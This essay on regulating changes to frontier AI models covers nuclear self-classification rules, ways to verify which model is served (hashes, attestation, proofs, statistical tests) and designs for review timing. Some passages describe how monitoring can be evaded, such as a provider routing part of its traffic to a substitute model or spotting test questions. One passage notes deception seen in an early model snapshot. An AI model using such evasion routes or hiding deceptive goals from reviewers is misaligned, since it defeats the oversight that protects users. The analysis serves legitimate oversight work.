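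NRC inspectors had reviewed the company's 50.59 paperwork in 2009 and found no problem with it. After the leak, they noticed that the company had switched to a different computer program for its stress calculations without showing that the NRC had approved the program for that purpose. The NRC treated this as a minor violation because it had approved it. The NRC's inspector general later found that the company had changed at least 14 calculation methods without mentioning them in the screening.

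Officials disagreed about whether the company should have asked for permission. World Nuclear News' *NRC overlooked San Onofre steam generator problem* reports that a former deputy head of the NRC's regional office told the inspector general that it should have, and that the NRC would not have approved the design. The agency's final position, in Dean's *Revised Director's Decision Under 10 CFR 2.206*, was that no amendment had been necessary. But the decision also records that an NRC panel saw no need to establish conclusively whether the gaps in the paperwork would have required one. The plant had closed by then, so there was little practical reason to find out, but leaving the question open makes the agency's position less convincing.

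Dapas and colleagues concluded that the rule was still adequate, even for large replacements. They attributed the leak to a design error that the company hadn't recognised and so hadn't considered in its evaluation. They also pointed out that 50.59 only determines who must approve a change, and that the company should have verified the design beforehand under separate rules.

This defence is correct but incomplete, and it shows the main weakness of self-classification, which is that a company can't report a risk it has overlooked. Even an honest AI developer that mistakenly believes a week of training only improved the model's formatting will call the change small, and may therefore not run the test that would show otherwise. An outside reviewer might also miss the problem, but would at least not start from the developer's assumptions.

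Inspections catch only some of these mistakes. NRC inspectors look at samples, and the agency had records of reviewing only two of the six updates to San Onofre's safety report over ten years. In the 2016 audit, inspectors complained that the guidance didn't clearly define "more than minimal". One inspector with over ten years of experience had consulted the original rulemaking documents to work out what it meant. The NRC decided to stop reviewing the owners' two-yearly summaries from October 2016 and to rely on inspections instead.

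The case for letting companies classify most changes themselves is still strong. The industry does about 49,000 screenings and evaluations a year, according to the 2016 audit. If each needed approval, reviewers would miss important cases among the trivial ones, and owners might put off useful repairs. Requiring approval would also delay urgent fixes by AI developers. OpenAI used a new system prompt to reduce GPT-4o's sycophancy within days, and a 30-day wait would have left users with the more sycophantic version.

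The low number of amendment requests can't show whether plant owners classify their changes correctly. Most changes probably are minor, and owners may redesign others until they no longer meet any of the criteria, which is partly the rule's purpose. But the number would also be low if owners regularly underestimated how significant their changes were. To find out, the NRC would have to re-examine a random sample of the changes that owners had screened out and publish how many it would have classified differently.

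Regulators can review some changes in advance and leave the rest to the company. About 100 reactors each produce five evaluations a year, so the NRC could ask to see all 500 or so before the changes took effect and leave the other 99 percent of screenings as they are. AI regulators could similarly keep a short list of changes that developers must always report beforehand. Further training, weaker safeguards and new tools would be obvious candidates, while developers could just log most edits to the system prompt.

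The AI laws currently require less than the nuclear rule does. A nuclear plant's owner must write down why a change needs no licence amendment and keep records of physical changes until the licence ends, and NRC inspectors work at the site. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish its general criteria, but not to explain why it decided that a particular update did not meet them. Keeping those reasons on file would take little work, and an investigator could read them after an incident.

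A regulator should also be careful about what the developer compares each change with. Under 50.59, a nuclear plant's owner compares each change with a safety report that counts as including earlier changes, so the starting point moves each time. Ten changes that each raise a risk by 5 percent would raise it by about 63 percent in total, even though the owner might reasonably call each one minimal. Nuclear plants have other fixed limits that restrict this drift. An AI developer often has no such limits and may update its product every few weeks, so it should compare each new version with both the version that reviewers last examined and the one it replaces.

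## Technical ways to identify the model being served

A rule requiring a new review after further training is hard to enforce if nobody outside the company can tell that the weights have changed. Identifying a weights file exactly is easy, but showing that it produces the answers users get is much harder.

### Cryptographic hashes

A cryptographic hash is a short value that a program computes from a file. The same file always gives the same value, and changing even one bit gives a different one.

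A toy hash function starts with 7 and, for each weight, multiplies the running total by 31, adds the weight and keeps the last three digits. For a model with the weights 12, 45 and 8, the totals are 229, 144 and 472, so the hash is 472. If further training changes the 45 to 46, the totals become 229, 145 and 503, so the hash is 503.

This toy hash has only 1,000 possible values, so someone trying to cheat could quickly find other weights that also give 472. The widely used function SHA-256 has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, and there is no publicly known practical way to find two files with the same value. In a computer's memory, the words "hello" and "Hello" differ by a single bit, but their SHA-256 values begin with 2cf24dba and 185f8db3.

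The method also works for very large models. Tinfoil (2026), a company that runs open models for customers, splits the weights into four-kilobyte blocks and hashes each one. It then hashes groups of these hashes until a single 32-byte value remains. For Kimi K2, a 554-gigabyte model, packaging the files and computing the hash took 13 minutes and 25 seconds.

A reviewer can safely keep a hash of the model's weights while the developer keeps the weights, because nobody can rebuild a model from a 32-byte hash. But a hash shows only whether two files are identical. If it changes, the reviewer can't tell from the hash whether the developer trained the model for another month or saved the same weights in a different file format.

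### Signed manifests

A hash of the weights identifies only part of the released system, which also includes prompts, filters and software. A manifest lists all the relevant files with the hash of each. The developer signs the manifest with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check who signed it and whether anything has changed since.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has a standard for signing AI models. One signature covers the weights, configuration files and any other files in the bundle, according to *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025). NVIDIA uses the standard to sign every model version in its catalogue.

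A manifest for a safety review would need to cover more than most published models include:

| Part | What the manifest would record |
|---|---|
| Weights | The hash of every file and the numerical precision |
| System prompt | The hash of the text, with a placeholder for details such as today's date |
| Filters | The hashes of the filter models and the scores at which they block a request |
| Routing | Which requests go to another model, and that model's hash |
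| Serving software | Versions and settings, including limits on reasoning |

The standard doesn't yet have agreed fields for most of this, but it treats a model as a folder of files, so a developer could put the prompt and settings in the same folder. On OpenSSF's podcast *What's in the SOSS?* (2026), Mihai Maruseac described plans for a second version that would collect signed statements about a model in one file. A statement might give the model's score on a test or identify it as a rounded copy of another model.

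Signed test results could be useful to a regulator because a result tied to a hash identifies exactly which checkpoint the developer tested. OpenSSF's working group has not yet settled the format. If each statement is a separate line, someone could delete an unwelcome one.

A signature also protects people who download models. Maruseac said that security researchers had uploaded malicious models under the Llama name to show that people can't rely on a familiar name. A signature check would expose these models, but it can't show that a model is safe, since a developer can sign a dangerous one.

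### Why a matching hash on file is not enough

Suppose reviewers test a checkpoint and record its hash, and after the launch the developer shows them a stored file with the same hash. The developer's servers could still be running a different file, and users could not tell from the text they receive which weights produced it.

The company might be serving a cheaper version to save money, or it might have made a mistake, as Anthropic did when a routing fault sent requests to the wrong servers. Usage logs show that somebody called the model but not which weights produced the answer, according to *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, an article by the consultancy noze. Sharif notes in a draft internet standard that no production system signs each answer in a way that ties it to a particular model version.

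### Hardware attestation

In hardware attestation, a secure processor measures the software it loads and signs the result. It works roughly as follows:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip and issues a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When the server starts, the processor hashes the software it loads.
3. The processor signs this measurement.
4. The user's program checks the signature and the certificate, compares the measurement with the expected value, and only then sends a request.

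The processor also encrypts the memory, so the company operating the server can't easily read or alter its contents. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), NVIDIA's systems extend this protection to the graphics processors (GPUs) that run the model and the connections between them.

This doesn't automatically cover the weights. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) explains that the GPU's own report identifies its firmware and driver. The server normally loads the weights after the processor has taken its measurement. Tinfoil solves this by including the expected hash of the weights in the startup settings that the processor measures. The operating system then checks every block it reads from the disk and returns an error if the block doesn't match. Android phones have used the same mechanism since 2013 to detect changes to their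 system files.

*Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes a simpler arrangement. The measured software contains the expected hashes of the weights and configuration, and a loader checks the files against them once before the model starts. The measurement also covers the startup commands, which an operator could otherwise use to switch to a lower precision.

The protection slows a running server only a little. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested a small Llama model on one NVIDIA H100 with and without the protection. With 64 simultaneous requests, the protected server produced 943 fragments of text per second instead of 971, a loss of about 3 percent. With a single request, the loss was about 15 percent. In Tinfoil's tests, checking the weights made them take about 80 percent longer to load, but loading normally happens only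 when the server starts.

Attestation moves the user's trust from the company running the model to the company that made the chip. According to noze, NVIDIA excludes sophisticated physical attacks from the scope of its H100 protection. *From Models to Services* (2026) also lists attacks that infer secrets from side effects such as timing. An attested server could also forward some requests to an unattested one, so the reviewer has to inspect the measured software to confirm that it doesn't forward them.

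The provider must cooperate too, because customers can't enable attestation. Customers of a closed model can't compute the hash of its weights, but they can see whether the hash stays the same from day to day. A reviewer who recorded the hash during testing could confirm that the servers are using the reviewed checkpoint.

Large companies already use attestation, mainly for privacy. In *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple announced the extension of its attested service to Google's data centres, for models built with technology from Google's Gemini family. Google's *Private AI Compute* gives some features access to Google's most capable Gemini models, running on Google's own chips. Google checks each server against internal reference values, according to noze, so an outsider can't tell from that check alone which checkpoint is running.

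Cohere's *Remote Attestation* lets business customers verify the code on a server before they send data. Anthropic and a security company published a design in June 2025 but called it an early sketch. There seems to be no public case in which a regulator has used attestation to match a leading model to the checkpoint it reviewed.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof would let a provider show that particular weights produced an answer without revealing the weights or relying on a chip maker. The provider first publishes a commitment, which fixes the weights much as a hash does, and then attaches a proof to the answer. Anyone can check the proof against the commitment.

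It may seem surprising that checking can take less work than running the model. Most of a language model's work is multiplying tables of numbers, and a random test can expose a wrong product. Suppose a provider claims that A × B = C, where

A = (1 2 / 3 4), B = (5 6 / 7 8), C = (19 22 / 43 50)

and the slash separates the rows. The checker picks two random numbers, say 2 and 1. Multiplying B by them gives 16 and 22, and multiplying A by that gives 60 and 136. Multiplying C by 2 and 1 also gives 60 and 136, so the claim passes. If the provider had changed the 50 to 51, the last number would have been 137.

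For tables with 10,000 rows and columns, this test takes about 300 million multiplications, whereas recomputing the product the usual way takes a trillion. In this simple version, the checker sees all the numbers. Zero-knowledge systems also use random challenges, but combine them with commitments that keep the weights hidden.

Producing the proof is the expensive part. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, measured the cost for one layer of a seven-billion-weight model. Proving the computation took 249 to 341 times as long as running it. They also collected published figures for several systems, which used different hardware and settings:

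| System | Model | Time to prove |
|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion weights | 803 seconds for one pass over 2,048 fragments of text |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3, 270 million weights | 0.69 to 0.94 seconds per fragment |
| Attestable | Gemma 4, 31 billion weights | 0.019 seconds per fragment |

Attestable's speed of 53 fragments per second would be fast enough for many practical uses. In August 2026, its system could handle about 16,000 fragments at once, a sixteenth of what Gemma 4 accepts. According to noze, the start-up had not said which proof method it used, so outsiders could not judge how hard its proofs would be to forge.

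Attestable's system also rounds the numbers in its matrix multiplications to integers. A proof of the rounded computation doesn't show that the original model would have given the same answer, and the studies of rounding found that it can change which requests a model refuses. Reviewers would therefore have to test the rounded version, since that is the version the provider can prove it ran.

A valid proof establishes only a specific statement, which may be weaker than what reviewers need. In one public version of zkLLM's code, Xia and colleagues found that the proof did not depend on the values of the weights, so it would still pass if somebody changed them. A provider can also commit to weights that look like a large model but do the work of a much smaller one. Reviewers can prevent the second problem by testing the model and recording its commitment at the same time.

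Proving only some answers would reduce the computing required. If a proof takes 250 times as much computing as an answer, proving one answer in 10,000 adds about 2.5 percent to the total. If a provider used the wrong model for 1 percent of its answers, reviewers who demanded proofs for 300 answers chosen at random would have about a 95 percent chance of catching at least one wrong-model answer. The provider would have to commit to every answer's computation before the reviewers chose, so that it couldn't switch models after learning which answers they had picked.

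Other methods need less computation but provide less certainty. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method in which the provider commits to all the intermediate values in a computation, then reveals only those along a path through the network. For a seven-billion-weight model, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full proof with zkLLM. However, checking a single path can miss an alteration elsewhere in the network. *TOPLOC*, by Ong and colleagues, stores a fingerprint of the model's internal values in 258 bytes for every 32 fragments of text. The verifier needs the model's weights to check the fingerprint, so a developer that keeps its weights private would have to share them with the verifier.

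The largest model in Xia and colleagues' comparison has 31 billion weights. Memory is an obstacle as well as time, and DeepProve could not run a seven-billion-weight model in any configuration they tried. No published result covers a leading closed model at full size.

### Statistical tests from outside

An auditor can also compare the answers from a service with those from a trusted copy of the model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed an early method that needs only text. The auditor sends the same prompts to both, collects several answers to each, and counts the positions at which two answers have the same fragment of text. The test statistic is:

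D = matches within the trusted sample + matches within the service's sample − 2 × matches between the samples

Each term is an average over pairs of answers to the same prompt. Suppose the trusted copy completes a sentence about the sky with "blue and clear" and "blue and bright", while the service gives "grey and wet" and "grey and dull". The two answers within each sample match at the first two words. Answers from different samples match only at "and", so D = 2 + 2 − 2 × 1 = 2. If both samples came from the same model, D would be close to zero on average.

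To find out whether a value of D could be due to chance, the auditor repeatedly shuffles the answers between the two groups and recalculates D. If the original value is larger than nearly all the shuffled ones, the auditor concludes that the service differs from the trusted copy.

With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4 percent, meaning it typically detected about three quarters of the cases in which Gao and colleagues had rounded a model's weights or added a hidden watermark to its text. It also detected further training of a small model more than half the time after only 42 steps. It was much worse at detecting a mild reduction in precision, from 32 to 16 bits.

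Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints (points of access to a model) that offered four Llama models in the summer of 2024. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Eleven endpoints gave answers that differed detectably from those of Meta's published weights, and some differed as much as a different model's answers would. This doesn't prove that any provider substituted another model, because undisclosed settings or software faults can also change the answers.

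Cai and colleagues showed how a provider could defeat such tests. When the provider sent only 20 percent of requests to a rounded version of the model, the test by Gao and colleagues did no better than chance. A provider could also recognise well-known test questions and send those to the genuine model. Comparing answers word for word doesn't work either, because even with randomness switched off, the answers from commercial services never exactly matched those from a local copy in 100 trials.

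The probabilities a model assigns to each fragment of text give a stronger signal, but the provider has to reveal them. In March 2025, OpenAI offered them for the 20 most likely fragments, and Anthropic did not offer them.

*API-TAIL* (2026), a newer test by researchers at TokenRhythm Technologies, tries to distinguish a partial swap from legitimate differences in settings. It measures how surprising each answer would be if it came from the claimed model. Then it adjusts for any shift that affects all the answers, such as a higher temperature (a setting that makes the text more random), and counts the answers that are still unusually surprising.

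An audit of 200 requests cost under 16 cents in API charges. Across 26 endpoints that the researchers treated as honest, the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9 percent. When 10 percent of answers came from another model, the test detected the swap at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Two older methods, including the one by Gao and colleagues, detected no swaps in the settings where the researchers compared them.

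The failure most relevant to safety reviews involved an earlier release of the same model. In tests with longer answers and default settings, *API-TAIL* never detected a 10 percent swap to Qwen3.6-27B served from the developer's own platform, even with 400 requests. When the same release was served by another provider, it detected the swap 69 percent of the time with 200 requests. Two checkpoints a few weeks apart could be even more alike than two releases.

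False alarms are also a problem for models with adjustable reasoning. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports that its test flagged 78 percent of cases with a different base model and only 8 percent with a slightly different temperature. But it flagged 61 percent of cases where the same model switched between minimal and high reasoning effort. Disclosed rerouting could cause a similar problem, since a customer of Claude Fable 5.2 may get some answers from an older model.

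Most of these tests need a trusted copy of the model, which outsiders don't have for a closed model. Gao and colleagues suggest instead using answers from the same service at an earlier date. Reviewers could save answers during a review and compare them with answers they get through an ordinary customer account after launch. This could reveal a change since the review, but it can't show that the developer gave reviewers the right model to begin with.

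### Which method fits which review

| Method | What a successful check shows | Access needed | Largest known use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash or signed manifest | The stored files are the reviewed ones | The files, or a hash that the reviewer can trust | Public model catalogues |
| Hardware attestation | The server can load only the expected software and weights | Suitable chips and the provider's cooperation | Consumer services that use leading models, mainly for privacy |
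| Zero-knowledge proof | The committed weights produced this answer | The provider must generate the proof | A model with 31 billion weights |
| Statistical test | The test found no difference from the reference answers | A customer account and trusted answers or weights | Commercial services for open models |

For a closed frontier model, attestation seems the most practical today because it works at full scale and adds little overhead. The reviewer would have to record the hash during testing and inspect the software that enforces it. Statistical tests are a useful addition because they don't require the provider's cooperation, but a pass is weak evidence that two checkpoints are the same.

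### Open-weight models

Reviewers of an open-weight model can publish the hash of the files they tested. Anyone who downloads the released model can compute its hash and compare the two. If the developer releases a different checkpoint, the public can find out within minutes, without special hardware or the developer's permission.

Nobody can control what happens to the files afterwards. Users can train the model to stop refusing, round its weights or combine it with other tools. A changed copy has a different hash, but the person running it usually doesn't have to show that hash to anyone. OpenSSF's planned signed statements could record that one model came from another, but someone who removed the safeguards would have little reason to add one.

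Many people use open models through companies that host them, and the audit of Llama endpoints suggests that they may not get exactly what the developer released. These customers can choose a host that offers attestation and compare the attested hash with that of the public files. Cryptographers are working on an alternative for people who don't want to trust the host or its hardware. The method in *Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference* (Gupta, Katz and Miers, 2026) lets a customer run a 70-billion-weight Llama model on a remote computer and verify the result with 179 megabytes of local storage, instead of the 140 gigabytes needed to run the model locally.

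## Ways to review a model that is still changing

Reviewers can use a hash or an attested server to detect that a developer has changed a model during a review. The rules must then specify how the change affects the deadline and which earlier test results still count. A regulator could use a freeze, a two-stage review, a bounded review or a staged release. How well each works depends partly on how long testers need with a model.

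### The time and access that testers want

Published standards mostly call for about four weeks of testing. Under AEF-1, a 2025 standard for outside evaluations that miclchen quotes, testers often need at least 20 business days for a substantially novel system. The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), by Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio, Marietje Schaake and colleagues, has the same period. Four weeks of testing would take up nearly all of a 30-day review and leave almost no time to fix anything the testers found.

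Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, explain what testers can do in that time. In one to three weeks they can run public benchmarks and standard attacks, which often reveal only the obvious weaknesses. They usually can't design new tests, build software adapted to the model or rerun tests that failed. Four weeks gives them a chance to do so, but few testers have had that long:

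| Model | Tester | Time with the model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Eight days |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | CAISI | One week, including at least two or three days of red teaming |

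The companies disclosed no such figures for many other models, so these cases may not be typical.

Testers also want to do more than chat with the model. Charnock and colleagues suggest matching the depth of access to the size of the change. Testers might only send questions and read the answers for a minor update, but for a big jump in capability they would also see some of the model's internal numerical values and could train it further on their own data. Deeper access can partly make up for a short review. For example, testers who can see the probabilities behind each answer need fewer runs to get an equally precise result.

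Information from the developer also helps. When METR tested GPT-5, OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist". METR wrote in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) that the answers made it more confident that the measured capabilities were not misleading.

In September 2026, frontier AI companies committed to giving outside evaluators employee-like access to training, testing and deployment, according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). An evaluator who already works inside the company could prepare before any review clock starts. Apollo welcomed the commitment but warned that it may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions.

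### How the four designs work

In a freeze, the developer submits the final version with its prompts, filters and tools, and any later change restarts the clock. The closest published proposal covers use inside the company, not public release. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) suggests that a developer file each checkpoint's hash with an auditor and then wait before using that checkpoint for anything except safety testing. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90. Training could continue during the wait, partly because developers would set aside fewer checkpoints for testing if they had to stop training each time. Several checkpoints could therefore be waiting at once, each with its own clock.

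A two-stage review runs the long tests on an early checkpoint, then repeats a shorter version of them on the final model. This fits how companies already work. According to the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, companies typically assess capabilities in one stage and safeguards in another, and outsiders can support both. Capability tests often take the longest and safeguards tend to change until just before release, so it makes sense to test capabilities early and safeguards late.

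In a bounded review, testers examine the most capable version of the model with its safeguards turned off, and the approval covers a stated range of later changes. They might find that this version completes 20 percent of a set of hacking exercises when the regulator's limit is 50 percent. The approval could then cover any later version that scores up to 35 percent and has no new tools. The 15 points between that score and the limit allow for measurement error and for skills the testers failed to bring out. Under the EU code, developers should include a similar safety margin in their own assessments and list foreseeable conditions under which the case for release would no longer hold. If the version without safeguards had scored 60 percent, reviewers could not approve the model based on its capabilities alone and would also have to test the safeguards of each version.

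A staged release starts with a small group of users, and the approval extends to more users as evidence comes in. The EU code lists this among its examples of safety measures. Executive Order 14409 also provides for trusted partners to get a model early, but it doesn't make general release depend on what happens while they use it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the lack of public criteria for choosing these partners.

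| Design | What starts the clock | What the developer lodges | What a change does to the deadline | How reviewers check conformity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze | Lodging the final version | The complete released system | Restarts it | The hashes and settings must match |
| Two-stage review | Lodging an early checkpoint | That checkpoint, then the final version with a list of changes | Moves it only if the final version arrives late | The hashes must match the final version, and bridging evidence links it to the early one |
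| Bounded review | Lodging the safeguards-off version | That version, the planned safeguards and the range of allowed changes | Nothing within the range, a new review outside it | A log of every version, with test results to compare with the limits |
| Staged release | Lodging the first candidate, then the start of each stage | The candidate, a list of users, a monitoring plan and the conditions for widening access | Pauses or extends the current stage | Attestation or hashes at every stage, plus monitoring reports |

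### A serious flaw on day 18

Take a model that a developer lodges on 1 March for a 30-day review. On day 18, 19 March, testers find a jailbreak that makes it help with attacks on company networks. The developer retrains the model for five days so that it refuses, and lodges the repaired version on 24 March. The release date depends on the design and on these assumptions:

- Without the flaw, the developer could launch on 31 March under all four designs.
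- The repair works at the first attempt, the testers find nothing else, and the developer launches as soon as it may.
- In the two-stage review, testers need ten days with the final version, which may overlap with the long tests.
- The bounded approval allows up to ten days of extra training on refusals, provided that the new version passes a three-day check of its safeguards and capability scores.
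- In the staged release, partners get the model after ten days of testing. The public gets it after 20 days of partner use, including at least ten with the version for release. Partners lose access when testers find the flaw and regain it after a three-day check of the repair.

| Design | Public release | Tests of the released version itself | Evidence from the earlier version |
|---|---|---|---|
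| Freeze | 23 April | The full 30 days | None needed |
| Two-stage review | 3 April | A ten-day repeat, including the jailbreak | The long capability tests |
| Bounded review | 31 March | A three-day check | The upper limit on capability |
| Staged release | 8 April | A three-day check and 12 days of partner use | 18 days of testing, overlapping with eight days of partner use |

The bounded review is the fastest, but its testers have the least time to find out whether the repair caused new problems. In the staged release, partners get the product on 11 March, long before anyone could under the other designs, but they use the flawed version for eight days.

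The ranking depends heavily on the type of flaw. If testers discovered on day 18 that the safeguards-off version had been running with a broken tool and was much better at hacking than the tests had shown, the upper limit would be invalid. The developer would have to submit a corrected version, and if that took five days, a new 30-day review would also end on 23 April.

### Whether a freeze discourages repair

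Finding and fixing flaws is a large part of a review's purpose, but under a freeze every fix delays the launch. The delay equals the day on which testers find the flaw plus the days the repair takes, which in this example is 18 + 5 = 23 days. The same five-day repair would delay the launch by seven days if testers found the flaw on day 2, but by 34 days if they found it on day 29. In the two-stage review, those delays would be zero and 14 days, respectively.

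These burdens could distort behaviour. A developer might argue that a late finding isn't serious, and a tester with a borderline result on day 28 might hesitate to report it. A developer might also put off fixing smaller flaws until after the launch, when no freeze applies.

Supporters of a freeze can reply that repairs are risky too. The SafeTune tests showed that even brief, harmless training can weaken refusals, and a developer rushing to fix a jailbreak could break something else. The prospect of a restart also encourages the developer to look for flaws before submitting the model, when they are easier to fix.

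Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) describes another problem, caused by repeated repairs. A developer that sees bad behaviour during training can change the training to remove it. Each change may be sensible, but after many rounds the developer may in effect have selected a model that no longer shows the warning signs, even if the cause remains. In the day-18 example, testers should therefore try new jailbreaks on the repaired model as well as the jailbreak that worked before.

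These replies make a good case for testing the repaired version properly, but they don't show that every test must be repeated. Under the EU code, a developer that finds a risk unacceptable must add protections and assess the model again, but it need not duplicate earlier work that is still appropriate. In the example, the developer could repeat all the refusal tests and keep the results of the biology knowledge tests if a quick check found no change.

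A freeze can have an exception for emergencies. Under annawang's proposal, the auditor could let a developer use one named checkpoint early to respond to a specific incident, such as a harmful model already causing damage. A higher body would then confirm or revoke the permission. A similar exception for public releases would help when a repaired model would replace a flawed one that people are already using.

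### What it costs to repeat the tests

Repeating a test can take hours or weeks. The earlier example of a non-inferiority test needed about 2,425 runs per version. If each run takes ten minutes and testers can do 100 at once, testing the repaired version takes about four hours. If each run is a ten-hour simulated attack on a network, it takes about ten days and more than 24,000 hours of total running time.

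A short second stage can therefore cover refusals and known jailbreaks well, but it can cover long exercises only roughly and leaves almost no time for studies with human participants. This is a reason to run the slow tests early and leave a wide safety margin around their results.

Staff time may limit reviews more than computing power does. Charnock and colleagues note that a longer evaluation takes up more of the time of the employees who oversee it, and suggest a dedicated contact person and standard terms to shorten negotiations. The Federation of American Scientists wants independent research centres to check the government's assessments. It accepts that this adds time but considers the delay manageable, because the centres already have government contracts, secure facilities and technical staff. This reduces the set-up work, but the centres would still need staff to be free when a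 review needs them.

### Fast release cycles

OpenAI published system cards for GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 on 9 July, 3 September and 17 November 2026. The gaps between them were 56 and 75 days. A 30-day review fits into either gap. A freeze with one repair, which took 53 days in the example, would have filled almost all of the first gap.

But a long review needn't reduce the number of releases, because a developer can train the next model while reviewers examine the current one. If a company wanted to release a version every 10 days and each review took 30, three reviews would be under way at any time. Each version would reach the public later, but the company could still release one every 10 days. The regulator would need about three times the staff, though, and the new-chemicals programme shows how a queue can grow when an agency has too few people.

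Small updates are harder to fit into any fixed period. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that auditors review each part of a company's work about as often as it changes. Auditors would assess governance once or twice a year, review releases and further training when they happen, and monitor fast-changing settings automatically. A certificate would name the model version and safeguards it depends on, and a material change would suspend or downgrade the certificate until auditors had done another review.

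This "live certification" is close to a bounded review that never ends. Its automatic monitoring of settings would quickly detect a changed filter, but not a new ability that nobody had thought to test. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no consensus on how large a change should trigger re-certification. Until there is, a company and its auditor could disagree about whether a certificate is still valid.

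### The value of an early start

Testers can use an early checkpoint to prepare, even if none of its scores count. They can connect their software, find out which exercises are too easy and write new ones. OpenAI gave METR its first checkpoint of GPT-5 on 10 July 2025. METR delivered preliminary results on 1 August, six days before the launch. If METR had first seen the model in August, it would have had less than a week before the launch.

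Starting early also causes less delay. Apollo Research points out that tests of a final checkpoint hold up the launch, whereas tests of earlier checkpoints can run alongside training. Apollo also suggests that an early checkpoint could reveal a harmful goal that the final one hides, because a model might pursue the goal openly at some point in training and later learn to conceal it. Apollo says it is very uncertain about this, and it has an interest in the answer because it intends to carry out such assessments itself. Still, the early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 that Apollo tested did show deception that later training largely removed, according to Anthropic. An outside reviewer would want to know whether that training removed the cause of the deception or only the symptoms.

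Testers given early access may spend weeks on a version the developer never releases. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model may change so much during 20 business days that the tested version is too different from the deployed one. Early access works best if the early results are treated as provisional and the review reserves a minimum period for the final version. Without that minimum period, a developer could give access early, submit the final version on day 29 and still meet the deadline.

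### Matching the design to the risk

A freeze suits open-weight models because avoiding a mistake that nobody can reverse is worth a few extra weeks. It is harder to justify for a hosted chat service, where the developer can withdraw a faulty version and may need to change its filters daily.

For a powerful hosted model, the two-stage review is probably the best general choice. It gives testers time for slow biology or hacking tests and still requires direct evidence about the released version's refusals. It depends on the developer honestly reporting what changed between the stages, so reviewers should repeat a few capability tests even when the developer describes the changes as minor.

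A bounded review works well for capabilities that remain far below the danger level even without safeguards. It lets the developer release frequent small improvements without a new review each time. It works poorly for deception or sycophancy, because no known version of a model shows how deceptive or sycophantic it could be at worst.

A staged release can reveal problems that no tester anticipated, if they show up in ordinary use. A small group of users can still miss rare faults. If a fault appears once in 100,000 conversations, vetted partners have a 90 percent chance of missing it in 10,000 conversations, but would see it about ten times in a million. These partners also have little reason to attack the safeguards, so a trial without incidents is weak evidence of what criminals could do. And where one successful misuse could kill many people, as with a biological weapon, regulators can't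 wait for evidence from use.

A regulator can combine the designs, for example by setting an upper limit on capability in a bounded review and then having the developer release the guarded model in stages. This adds little delay if the work overlaps, but it complicates the rules, which a small developer may struggle to follow.

People who favour reviews disagree about whether a late repair should move the deadline. Under the EU code, a developer may not release a model until it has judged the risks acceptable, however long that takes. In the day-18 example, De Mooy's default release would give the public the repaired model on 31 March unless officials sought a delay, and testers would have examined it for only a week. An automatic extension to give testers ten days with any repaired version would delay the launch by three days, and the developer would know the length of the delay in advance.
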